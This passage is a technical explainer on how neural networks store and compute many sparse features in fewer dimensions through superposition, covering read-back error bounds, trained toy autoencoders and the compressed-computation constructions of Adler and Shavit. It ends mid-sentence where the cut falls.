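# Low-rank compression of neural network activations into superposed features

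## What are compression and decompression maps?

A compression map is a matrix that turns a long list of feature values into a shorter list of neural network activations, and a decompression map is a matrix that estimates the long list from the short one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, use the pair to explain how a network can keep track of more properties of its input than it has numbers to store them in. Engineers also use the pair when they try to make a network narrower without badly harming its performance.

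### Layers, neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of n numbers, called activations, which one can picture as a point in n-dimensional space. To get to the next layer, a typical network multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each entry, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

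An entry that goes through such a function is a neuron. Some activation vectors have no neurons in this sense. One example is the residual stream in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, but little distinguishes the vector's individual coordinates. If one rotated the whole space and rotated the surrounding weights to match, the network would behave the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the starting point for most of this literature, therefore reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture makes special.

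A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or whether a picture contains a floppy ear. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage and colleagues treat a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. The more important assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, so the network records a feature's value by moving the activations that far along its direction. The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

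The other assumption is sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs. For example, very few sentences are about Martin Luther King, and very few image patches contain a dog's head. There are m features, of which k are nonzero on any one input. The interesting case is when k is far smaller than m and n is also smaller than m.

### The two matrices

Let x be the list of m feature values. The compression map C has n rows and m columns, and the activation vector is

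$$a = Cx = x_1c_1 + x_2c_2 + \dots + x_mc_m,$$

where column $c_j$ is the direction of feature j. People also call this assignment of directions to features the code. The decompression map D has m rows and n columns, and its estimate of the features is $\hat{x} = Da$. Putting the two together gives the read-back matrix $R = DC$, an m-by-m matrix with $\hat{x} = Rx$. For a single feature this says

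$$\hat{x}_i = R_{ii}\,x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij}\,x_j.$$

The first term is the feature's own value scaled by $R_{ii}$, which is ideally 1. The sum is interference, the amount that other features add to the reading. Only active features contribute to it, so sparsity greatly reduces it.

The names and letters come from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024). That paper fills C with random zeros and ones, mostly zeros, so that each feature adds its value to a small random set of neurons. D reads a feature by averaging the neurons in its set. The diagonal of R is exactly 1, and with high probability the other entries shrink in proportion to 1/log m. If the features are all 0 or 1 and at most two are active, a cutoff at 1/2 recovers every feature exactly.

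But that cutoff is a nonlinear step, and R alone could not have produced the same result. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. Everything R produces has passed through n dimensions, so R has rank at most n, while the m-by-m identity matrix has rank m. When n is smaller than m, R therefore cannot be the identity, whatever C and D are.

The system Cx = 0 has n equations in m unknowns, with n < m, so it has a nonzero solution. Some nonzero pattern of feature values therefore compresses to zero, and no decompression method, linear or not, can distinguish it from a blank input. Recovery can still be possible when only some patterns occur. Two inputs compress to the same vector only when their difference compresses to zero, and the difference of two inputs with k active features each has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every nonzero pattern that compresses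 to zero has more than 2k active features, then all inputs with k active features remain distinct after compression. Each of these inputs can then be recovered in principle, but this doesn't establish how simple the recovery procedure can be.

Later work on computation often requires a strict kind of simplicity. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a linear representation with error ε as one where each feature has a fixed affine function of the activations (a weighted sum plus a constant) that comes within ε of the feature's value on every allowed input, not just on average.

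### Superposition is more than neurons that respond to several things

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions. Researchers proposed it to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is different from polysemanticity, though people sometimes treat them as the same thing.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the claim that polysemantic neurons imply superposition. If two features each have their own neuron and the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the two feature directions remain at right angles, rotating back recovers both values perfectly, and R is the identity. Adler and Shavit note that the converse does hold,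 since a layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have neurons that take part in more than one feature.

Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder must recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. The second condition matters because overlap is easy to achieve without it. You can draw a thousand directions in a plane, but that doesn't mean a network could recover a thousand values from two numbers.

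### Two meanings of low-rank compression

The phrase "low-rank compression" covers two quite different things, and R has rank at most n in both.

The first is principal component analysis, or PCA. It keeps the n directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. If the features are independent and some vary more than others, R has ones on the diagonal for the n features that vary most and zeros everywhere else. Those n features are recovered without interference, and the others are lost. Methods that use principal components to narrow language models are compression in this sense.

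The second is superposition, which keeps all m features. Every diagonal entry of R is near 1, but keeping all the features makes some off-diagonal entries nonzero.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the difference. Put the three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each of length 1, and read each feature by projecting onto its own direction, so that D is the transpose of C:

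$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = C^{\top}C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that feature values are never negative. The readings for one, two and three active features, each with value 1, are then:

| True values | Reading from R | After a ReLU |
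|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the feature is recovered exactly. Shi and colleagues point out that this works at any strength, since doubling the feature also doubles the interference. With two active features, each subtracts 1/2 from the other, and the ReLU can't correct the error because it leaves positive numbers unchanged. With all three equally active, the directions cancel and the compressed vector is zero, the same as if no features were active.

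The third row fails because the information is lost. The second row still contains the information, since multiplying the readings by 2/3 and then subtracting the smallest from all three gives 1, 1, 0. It fails because a ReLU applied to each reading separately can't do that subtraction, which requires comparing the readings. Whether a code works therefore depends on the decoder as well as the directions.

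It also depends on how much error is allowed. Without the ReLU, the triangle is not a good linear representation even when at most one feature is ever active. The readings in the table are off by up to 1/2, and the best possible affine readout, which scales them by 2/3 and adds 1/6, is still off by 1/6.

The triangle has a lower expected error than dropping a feature when features are sparse. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Any two-dimensional compression with an affine readout has an expected squared error, summed over the features, of at least p(1 − p), the variance of one feature. The triangle with a ReLU has an error of 1/2 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected error is 1.5p²(1 + p). This is smaller than p(1 − p) when p is below 1/3, and about twelve times smaller at p = 0.05. The PCA approach has the lower error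 when p is above 1/3. Finding how much interference is unavoidable for general m and n requires a separate calculation.

### What trained toy networks do

Somebody chose the triangle by hand. Elhage and colleagues asked whether ordinary training would find codes like it, and built about the smallest network that could answer. It is an autoencoder, a network whose task is to reproduce its own input after passing it through a bottleneck:

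$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(C^{\top}Cx + b).$$

The decompression map is again the transpose of C, and training adjusts C and the bias b. In the synthetic inputs, each feature is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity level, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which weights its squared error in the training loss. The control is the same network trained without the ReLU.

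At every level of sparsity, the control learned only the n most important features, much as PCA would, without superposition. The ReLU version did the same on dense inputs but began to use superposition as the inputs became sparser. With five features and two dimensions, it represented only the two most important features on dense inputs, at right angles. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four features, as two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it represented all five, as a pentagon.

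The loss explains why one small nonlinearity makes such a difference. For the linear network it has roughly the form

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|c_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(c_j \cdot c_i)^2.$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In a linear network, the rise in the second sum always cancels the gain from each extra feature beyond n. With a ReLU, when feature i is the only active feature and has value 1, the interference term becomes $I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_j \cdot c_i + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap then adds nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bias removes the effect of small positive overlaps too. As features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature increasingly dominate the loss.

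In a larger run, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, many of the features formed small regular shapes in separate subspaces: opposite pairs, tetrahedra, and the triangle from the worked example. When two features always appeared together and there was no room for both, the network instead stored their sum, as PCA would, so the two kinds of compression can coexist in one network.

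Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to generalize to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would. They also used unlimited data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, notes that the first study covered only the regime in which a network cannot overfit.

### From storing to computing

In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied sparse coding, which describes each input as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary, as a possible strategy of the visual cortex. Compressed sensing, which took shape in the 2000s, showed that a vector of length m with k nonzero entries can be recovered from far fewer than m linear measurements, on the order of k log(m/k). The recovery procedure solves an optimization problem for each input, but a network layer applies only one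 matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the limits from compressed sensing as an upper bound on what their toy network could do.

They added the idea that x holds the activations of an "idealized, disentangled larger model", a network with one neuron per feature, and that the network we observe is a projection of it. On this view, the small network noisily simulates the large one. The large network is usually hypothetical, but a transformer compiled from a known program can serve as a real one.

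The autoencoder only returns its input, but a simulation also has to compute with the values it holds. Elhage and colleagues tested one computation by training networks with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), uses two neurons per feature and would need 200. When the features were sparse enough, the trained networks learned useful approximations in which every neuron helped compute many features.

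The absolute value acts on each feature separately, so the task doesn't require combining features. Hänni and colleagues describe the 2022 models as involving almost no computation, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) calls the computation in them largely trivial. A harder test is whether a small layer can combine superposed features into new ones, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both present", while keeping interference under control. Adler and Shavit show that it can for certain logical functions of very sparse inputs. They design the layer with wide matrices and multiply these together in advance, so the finished network contains only n-by-n matrices and never forms the long list.

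That is a construction, and it is unclear whether gradient descent finds anything similar. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) and *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) point to different answers.

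## How large is the error when features are read back?

The error on feature i is its reading minus its true value:

$$\hat{x}_i - x_i = \sum_j (R - I)_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where I is the identity matrix. If R has ones on its diagonal, the feature's own term drops out and only interference is left. How big the sum gets depends a lot on whether one asks about the worst input or an ordinary one.

We call the off-diagonal entries of R overlaps because they are the dot products of pairs of feature directions when D is the transpose of C. If k features are active, no feature value is larger than 1 in size, and no overlap is larger than μ in size, the error is at most kμ. It reaches this bound only if all k features contribute errors of size μ with the same sign. On an ordinary input, the contributions have mixed signs and partly cancel. If the signs look random, the variance of the error is k times the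 mean squared overlap, so its typical size is √k times the root-mean-square overlap. With 100 active features whose overlaps are equal in size, the worst-case error is 100 times the size of one overlap, and the typical error is 10 times.

### The floor from rank

A short calculation shows how far R has to be from the identity when n is smaller than m. Take R symmetric, with ones on the diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to m, the sum of the diagonal, and at most n of them are nonzero. The squares of n numbers with a fixed sum are smallest when the numbers are equal, so the squared eigenvalues sum to at least n(m/n)² = m²/n. For a symmetric matrix, that sum equals the sum of all the squared entries. The diagonal accounts for m of it, so the m(m − 1) overlaps have a mean square of at least

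$$\frac{m^2/n - m}{m(m-1)} = \frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}.$$

The same floor holds when D is not the transpose of C and R is not symmetric, with singular values in place of eigenvalues.

The largest overlap is at least as big as the root-mean-square overlap, so μ is at least the square root of this expression. This is the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. With m = 3 and n = 2 the bound is 1/2, which the triangle from the previous section meets exactly, so no three directions in a plane can have a smaller μ. Shi and colleagues explain that a code of unit-length directions reaches the minimum mean square exactly when it is a tight frame, meaning that its directions cover the n dimensions evenly. Individual overlaps in a tight frame can still differ.

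When the number of features m is much larger than the number of dimensions n, the minimum root-mean-square overlap is close to 1/√n and hardly depends on m. With 1,000 dimensions, going from 10,000 features to 100,000 raises this minimum only from 0.0300 to 0.0315.

Rearranged, the bound shows that m features need at least m/(1 + ε²(m − 1)) dimensions if no overlap may exceed ε. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) credits this form to the mathematician Noga Alon. It levels off at 1/ε² as m grows, but Alon also proved a sharper bound, of order log m/(ε² log(1/ε)), which keeps growing. So if features are added without adding dimensions, the largest overlap slowly increases even though the average overlap levels off.

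The floor can also be seen as a limit on the features' total dimensionality. For a feature with a unit-length direction, Elhage and colleagues define dimensionality as 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with every feature, including itself. These values sum to at most n across all features. Each direction in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the average is at most 1/10. Dimensionality describes only geometry, so a feature with a dimensionality of 1/10 may or may not be readable.

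### A thousand dimensions, ten thousand features

For example, with n = 1,000 dimensions and m = 10,000 features that are each 0 or 1, the lowest possible root-mean-square overlap is 0.03. For a code that achieves this, the typical error is √10 × 0.03, or about 0.095, when 10 features are active, and 0.30 when 100 are active.

We count a feature as active if its reading is above 1/2, and treat the error as Gaussian. At k = 10, the cutoff is 5.3 standard deviations from both possible true values, so a given feature is misread about 7 times in 100 million. With 10,000 features, about one input in 1,500 has at least one misread feature.

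At k = 100 the cutoff is only 1.7 standard deviations away, and nearly 5 percent of features are misread. The readout misses about 5 of the 100 active features and wrongly reports about 470 of the 9,900 inactive ones as active, so about five in six of the features it reports are not there. Raising the cutoff to 1 would leave only about 4 false reports but would miss half of the active features. Errors grow quickly with k, from about one per input at k = 20 to about 475 at k = 100.

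*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested a Gaussian approximation on random codes with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, running 40,000 trials for each setting. The predicted failure rate approached the measured one as failures became rare. However, the comparison stopped at failure rates of 0.25 percent, so the estimate of one failure in 1,500 inputs is an extrapolation. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in overlap. Using a random code's root-mean-square overlap of about 0.0316 instead of 0.0300 raises it to one input in 350.

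In the worst case, an absent feature reads as fully present. For every feature in a random code of this size, the ten largest positive overlaps with other features add up to slightly more than 1. The worst case occurs when exactly those ten other features are active.

There are about 3 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features from 10,000, so an input with random features will essentially never activate the bad set. But real features don't occur at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often appear together and can have similar directions. This interference is useful when both features are present, as they usually are, because each raises the reading of the other. It causes an error when the text is about Christmas in July, because "Christmas" still raises the reading of "December".

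### Squared error can mislead

Researchers often report total squared error, which has a different minimum. If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected total is the sum of the squared entries of R − I. When R has ones on its diagonal, this sum is at least m(m − n)/n, which is 90,000 in the example. Shi and colleagues note that a freely chosen linear read-back can reduce the sum to m − n, or 9,000, but no further, because no matrix of rank n is closer to the identity.

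For a tight frame, the second read-back is the first multiplied by n/m. Its error is a tenth as large, but it also shrinks every reading to a tenth of its size, including the reading of a feature that is present. Reporting zero for every feature would give an error of 10,000. The second read-back, which is the best linear one, removes only a tenth of that error, while the first, which has ones on its diagonal, gives an error nine times as large as reporting zero.

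At k = 10, applying a cutoff of 1/2 to the read-back almost always finds the right ten features, despite the large squared error. Applying a cutoff of 1/20 to the shrunken readings gives exactly the same answers. Squared error adds up thousands of small errors on inactive features, but a cutoff ignores them, so a large squared error doesn't show that the features are unreadable.

### Guarantees that cover every input

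The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the usual reason for thinking that a space can hold many nearly perpendicular directions. *On the distance to low-rank matrices in the maximum norm* (2023) states the lemma as follows: any finite set of points in a high-dimensional space can be mapped into a lower-dimensional one while approximately preserving pairwise distances. Applying the lemma to m perpendicular directions gives m nearly perpendicular ones in fewer dimensions.

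Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, fill C with entries of +1/√n or −1/√n, chosen by coin flips. The chance that two given columns overlap by more than μ is at most 2exp(−nμ²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that about 4 ln(m)/μ² dimensions are enough to keep every overlap below μ. For a fixed μ, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with n.

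Setting μ = ε/k guarantees an error below ε on every input with k active features, and gives a width of about 4k² ln(m)/ε² for m features. For k = 10 and ε = 1/2, a million features can be compressed into about 22,000 dimensions, but ten thousand features would need nearly 15,000 dimensions, so they would not be compressed.

Might a cleverer code avoid the k²? Garg and colleagues prove that it can't by much. For any C and D, and for m large enough compared with k, the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). The proof supposes that n is smaller than this and builds an input that breaks the guarantee:

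1. By Alon's sharper bound, any group of about m/(4k) features contains a pair with an overlap above ε/k.
2. If every group that size contains such a pair, then there must be very many such pairs. This follows from Turán's theorem, a result about how many edges a graph must have.
3. Some feature therefore has large overlaps with at least 2k others, and at least k of those overlaps have the same sign.
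4. Switching on those k features pushes the reading off by more than ε.

The proof uses R rather than the angles between feature directions. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the feature directions are nearly parallel but interference is still low. They add one long vector to every column of C and another to every row of D. Because these two vectors are nearly perpendicular, the readouts barely respond to the component that all the features share. A high cosine similarity between two feature directions therefore does not prove that the features interfere, unless the readout directions are the same as the feature directions or all the vectors have length close to 1.

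Vompa asks for less and gets by with far fewer dimensions. Fix a set of k active features, then draw a random code. Without other noise, the chance that any reading is off by ε or more is at most δ once

$$n \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

For a million features, k = 10, ε = 1/2 and δ = 1 percent, this is about 1,500 dimensions instead of 22,000. However, a single code fails on average for up to 1 percent of active sets, and these could be sets that occur often in the data. If the activations are themselves noisy, the variance of that noise adds to the variance of the interference, so fewer features can be active at once.

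### Nonlinear decoders

Garg and colleagues show that adding a ReLU to a linear readout doesn't reduce the width needed for a uniform guarantee, even though a ReLU made the triangle work. Suppose that the features are 0 or 1, and that a linear readout with a bias and a ReLU gives a positive number exactly when a feature is active. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so the readout before the ReLU must already have been higher on every input with the feature than on every input without it. A linear readout with a cutoff could therefore detect the feature just as well, and the nearly quadratic lower bound applies to that readout too.

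An even smaller code from Shi and colleagues shows what the ReLU did for the triangle. It stores two features in one number, a = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. However sparse the features are, a linear readout can't account for more than half of the variance of either one. If ReLU(a) and ReLU(−a) are the two readings instead, the unexplained fraction falls to p/(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p gets small. The improvement comes from replacing readings of −1 with 0. Those readings add a lot of squared error, but a cutoff at 1/2 would already have classified the feature as inactive.

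Sparse optimization, the recovery method of compressed sensing, reduces the required width to the order of k log(m/k). The standard version, basis pursuit, picks the feature list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activations. If C approximately preserves the length of every sparse vector, as suitable random matrices do, basis pursuit exactly recovers every input with k active features.

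| Read-back | What the guarantee covers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map (Garg and colleagues) | Every input with k active features, error below ε | Order k² log m is enough; at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU (Garg and colleagues) | Every 0-or-1 input, active features distinguished from inactive ones | At least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
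| One linear map, random code (Vompa) | Any one active set, with high probability | Order k log m is enough |
| Sparse optimization | Every input with k active features, exactly | Order k log(m/k) is enough |

Linear reading is therefore not expensive in itself. The k² appears only when one fixed linear map has to work on every input.

Better decoders could improve this only up to a point. Choosing k active features out of m takes on the order of k log(m/k) bits of information, or about 111 bits for 10 features out of 10,000. If each activation holds a fixed number of bits, no decoder can beat that rate by more than a constant factor. With unlimited precision, this limit disappears, because a single activation could store any number of 0-or-1 features as its binary digits, but the slightest noise would scramble them.

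Iterative hard thresholding, which Vompa also discusses, is closer than basis pursuit to something a network could do. It reads all the features, keeps the k largest readings, computes the activations those would have produced, and uses the difference from the actual activations to correct the readings before repeating. Each round needs matrix multiplications and a selection step, so a network might spread the rounds over several layers. An outside researcher has the additional problem that compressed sensing assumes one knows C, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out is unrealistic for a trained network.

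### How much loss superposition can save

All of these results concern recovery by a decoder that somebody chose. Training minimizes average loss, so one would also like to know the best loss that an autoencoder can reach. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, work this out for a close relative of the 2022 toy model. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, so that

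$$\hat{x} = (C^{\top}Cx)^q \quad \text{entry by entry, with } q = 1, 3, 5, \dots$$

Each feature is nonzero with probability p, and its values are symmetric around zero. All features are equally important, and there are more than $n^q$ of them.

Compared with outputting zero, a linear network reduces the squared error by an amount of order pn, whatever its code. So does a network with perpendicular feature directions, which represents n features and ignores the rest. With superposition and q of at least 3, the largest possible reduction is at most of order $pn^q$ and at least of order $\min(pn^q,\, np^{1/q})$. When p is below about $n^{-q}$, the two bounds agree, so the network does as well as if it had $n^q$ dimensions instead of n.

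The upper bound uses the fact that raising a dot product to the power q is the same as taking a dot product between two much longer vectors, which contain all the products of q entries of the original vectors. The nonlinear readout is therefore a linear readout from $n^q$ numbers, each of which can reduce the error by only order p.

For the lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use $n^q$ directions whose overlaps are all of order 1/√n, about as small as the Welch bound permits. They raise each reading to the power q, which keeps a reading of 1 at 1 and shrinks an overlap to order $n^{-q/2}$. The squared interference from one active feature, summed over all $n^q$ readings, then stays bounded as n grows.

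This is a big gain, but the regime is extreme, since fewer than one of the network's $n^q$ features is active on average when p is below $n^{-q}$. For less sparse inputs, the bounds differ. The guaranteed saving is $np^{1/q}$, while the upper bound is of order n if the nonzero values follow a sufficiently well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. Simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions, 6,000 features and q = 3 followed the theory at small p but were ambiguous at larger p. The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, so it doesn't establish $n^q$ as the capacity of the original toy model.

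### What the next layer can use

A later layer needs readings that it can compute with, which is more than an observer needs to guess the features. Hänni and colleagues compare three definitions of linear representation for features that are 0 or 1:

- A feature has a weak linear representation if some linear readout is always higher when the feature is present than when it is absent. The gap can be as small as you like.
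- A set of features has an ε-linear representation, the kind defined earlier, if every readout is within ε on every allowed input.
- A set of features has a ReLU-linear representation with error ε if applying a ReLU to linear readouts gives a list of values whose expected distance from the true list is below ε.

Suppose the next layer has to compute "feature 1 and feature 2 are both present". With exact values, a single neuron computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If each reading is only within ε of the exact value, the output is within 2ε of the right answer. The new feature therefore also has a linear representation, with twice the error. As long as ε is below 1/4, a cutoff at 1/2 still correctly separates the cases where both features are present from the rest.

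Weak representation offers no such guarantee. Hänni and colleagues consider points in a square centered at zero, where feature 1 means that the first coordinate is positive and feature 2 means that the second is. They claim that no ReLU layer of any width makes "both positive" linearly separable. Their proof sketch doesn't support a claim that strong. Three neurons can compute a₁ − ReLU(a₁ − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the coordinates. This equals the smaller coordinate, which is positive exactly when both are.

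But the argument does rule out a reading with a fixed gap. Inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together, and a ReLU layer with finite weights can't turn arbitrarily small differences into a jump from near 0 to near 1. The output again represents the feature only weakly, and any interference larger than the gap will destroy that representation.

ReLU-linear representation fails for a different reason. It limits only the average error. In the earlier example of two features stored as a = x₁ − x₂, the expected error after the ReLU is √2·p², about 0.00014 when p is 1 percent, so the representation is excellent by this definition. The error occurs only when both features are present, because a is then 0, just as it is when both are absent. No later layer, however large, can therefore compute whether both are present. Cleaning up m readings with ReLUs is also impractical,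 because it takes m neurons and the layer has only n.

Of the three definitions, only the ε version guarantees that the next layer receives usable feature values on every allowed input. Garg and colleagues find that it requires nearly k² dimensions when every set of k features is allowed. If mistakes on rare combinations are acceptable, a width closer to k log m could be enough.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) contrasts two ways that designers of explicit networks have handled the leftover error. Hänni and colleagues pass approximate values forward and alternate computation with layers that reduce the error, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage.

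## How can a smaller layer carry out a larger layer's computation?

So far, an observer outside the network has used all m readings. The network itself has to do its next computation while the features are still compressed into n numbers. Linear computations are the easiest to compress.

Suppose that a wide layer would turn the list of feature values x into Mx, where M is an m-by-m matrix. The small layer receives a = Cx and should output C′Mx, the new list in compressed form. Here C′ is the code for the outputs, which may or may not be the same as C. One could decompress a, apply M, and compress the result. All three steps are linear, so multiplying their matrices together gives a single compressed weight matrix

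$$T = C'MD.$$

T is n-by-n, so the wide matrices are needed only to construct the weights. With a million features and 40,000 neurons, M has a trillion entries and T has 1.6 billion.

The output of the small layer is

$$Ta = C'MDCx = C'Mx + C'M(R - I)x.$$

The first term is the right answer. In the second, (R − I)x lists the reading errors on all m features. The network can't remove these errors with a cutoff before applying M, because that would take m neurons. M and C′ therefore act on the errors too, and each output neuron receives a sum of many of them.

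### Permuting features

Adler and Shavit start with the case where M is a permutation matrix P, which only reorders the features. They require the result to be in the original code, so T = CPD. A later layer that reads feature 7 from certain neurons then gets the new feature 7 from those neurons. Without this requirement, the task would be trivial, because the designer could leave the activations as they are and relabel the columns of C.

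Recall that in their code each feature adds its value to a small random set of neurons, and D reads the feature by averaging over that set. Let ρ be the fraction of neurons in each set, which is of order log m/n. The noise from one active feature then builds up as follows:

1. An absent feature shares about ρ²n of its ρn neurons with the active one, so its reading is about ρ on average instead of 0.
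2. Each output neuron belongs to the sets of about ρm features, and T adds up the readings of all of them.
3. The total noise on the neuron is therefore about ρm × ρ = ρ²m, which is of order m log²m/n².

If n is a large enough multiple of √m log m, the noise stays below 1/4 on every neuron. The next layers can then remove it, since there are only n numbers to clean up. Two layers of ReLUs are enough to compute

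$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac14)\big),$$

which sends everything up to 1/4 to exactly 0 and everything from 3/4 upwards to exactly 1. A neuron that belongs to two active features should hold 2 and ends up at 1, but this does no harm, because the average over each active feature's set is still 1.

The step only works because the features are 0 or 1. If a feature could take any value between 0 and 1, the network couldn't distinguish a small value from noise.

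Computing the permutation takes a wider layer than storing the features. For a million features with at most two active, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss calculation in the previous section shows that about 900 dimensions are enough for storage with every reading off by less than 1/2. For the permutation, setting ρ to ln(m)/n and requiring the average noise from two active features to stay below 1/4 gives about 39,000 neurons, before any allowance for fluctuations. That is still far less than a million, but the gap between the widths needed for computation and storage grows with m, because storage needs a width of order log m when k is fixed.

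### An example with 121 neurons

A small code that can be checked by hand shows how 1,331 features can share 121 neurons. The numbers 0 to 10 form a field under arithmetic modulo 11. There are 11³ = 1,331 polynomials of degree at most 2 with coefficients in this field, and each one represents a feature. Each of the 121 neurons corresponds to a pair (t, v) of field elements. The feature with polynomial f uses the 11 neurons (t, f(t)), one for each t.

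Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, because their difference has at most two roots. Two features therefore share at most 2 of their 11 neurons. If D averages over each feature's neurons, its output is at least 1 for an active feature. For an absent feature, each active feature adds at most 2/11, so the output is at most 4/11 when two are active. A cutoff at 1/2 then recovers every input exactly. A cutoff between 10/11 and 1 works for five active features, because the output for an absent feature is then at most 10/11.

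So 121 neurons can store 1,331 features well. When one feature is active, 550 of the 1,330 absent features have a reading of 2/11, 220 have a reading of 1/11, and 560 have a reading of 0. Each of these errors is harmless on its own, but together they add up to 120, compared with a reading of 1 for the active feature.

Folding a random permutation through the same code brings those errors back. Each output neuron adds the readings of 121 features, one eleventh of the total, so it receives noise of about 120/11 ≈ 10.9, close to the 11 given by the formula ρ²m with ρ = 1/11. The signal is 1 and appears on 11 of the 121 neurons.

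A bias of about −11 would remove the average noise, but the noise varies between neurons because the permutation determines which readings each neuron adds. The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.87, so even the best cutoff puts roughly 30 percent of the neurons on the wrong side. Averaging the 11 neurons of each output feature before applying a cutoff reduces the standard deviation to about 0.27, but on a Gaussian estimate around 90 of the 1,330 absent features would still read as present. The bias is also right for only one value of k, since the average noise is about 22 with two active features and 0 with none.

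If the permutation does nothing, so that M is the identity, the average noise is the same as before, but it now has a pattern. Each of the active feature's own neurons receives exactly 21, and every other neuron receives exactly 10, so subtracting 10 and dividing by 11 recovers the original activations exactly. Some other permutations are just as easy, such as adding a fixed polynomial to every feature's polynomial, which only moves the neurons around.

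In general, an n-by-n matrix can compute the compressed output if and only if C′M sends to zero every pattern that C sends to zero. The identity meets this condition, but a random permutation almost never does. The layer size a linear map needs therefore depends on how well the map fits the code, and √m log m is the size needed to handle any permutation with one method.

Widening the layer to about 800 neurons while keeping 11 neurons per feature would reduce the average noise from one active feature to 1/4. That layer would be more than six times as wide as the one that stored the features without error. Adler and Shavit also prove a lower bound showing that their width for permutations is close to the smallest possible when one architecture must handle every permutation.

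### Giving each AND its own neurons

Most of a network's computation is nonlinear. If a wide layer applies a ReLU to each of m features, we can't multiply that step into T. The smaller layer has to apply the nonlinearity to its n neurons, each of which mixes many features.

The standard test is the logical AND from the previous section, where one neuron computed ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Computing m′ ANDs this way takes m′ neurons. Adler and Shavit aim to compute the same m′ outputs with about √m′ log m′ neurons, with both the inputs and the outputs compressed. They assume that at most two features are active.

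Their basic method gives each output a random set of neurons, of size about log m′, and sends both of its inputs there. They call these sets output channels:

1. D₀ estimates the features from the compressed input a.
2. C₀ adds each feature's estimate to the neurons of every output that uses it. On the neurons of "feature 3 and feature 8", the sum is 2 if both are present, 1 if one is, and 0 if neither is.
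3. A bias of −1 and a ReLU turn these sums into 1, 0 and 0.
4. D₁ reads each output by averaging over its set of neurons.
5. C₁ writes the m′ readings in a fresh random code, and thresholding cleans up the result.

Only the n-by-n products C₀D₀ and C₁D₁ remain in the finished network, which computes

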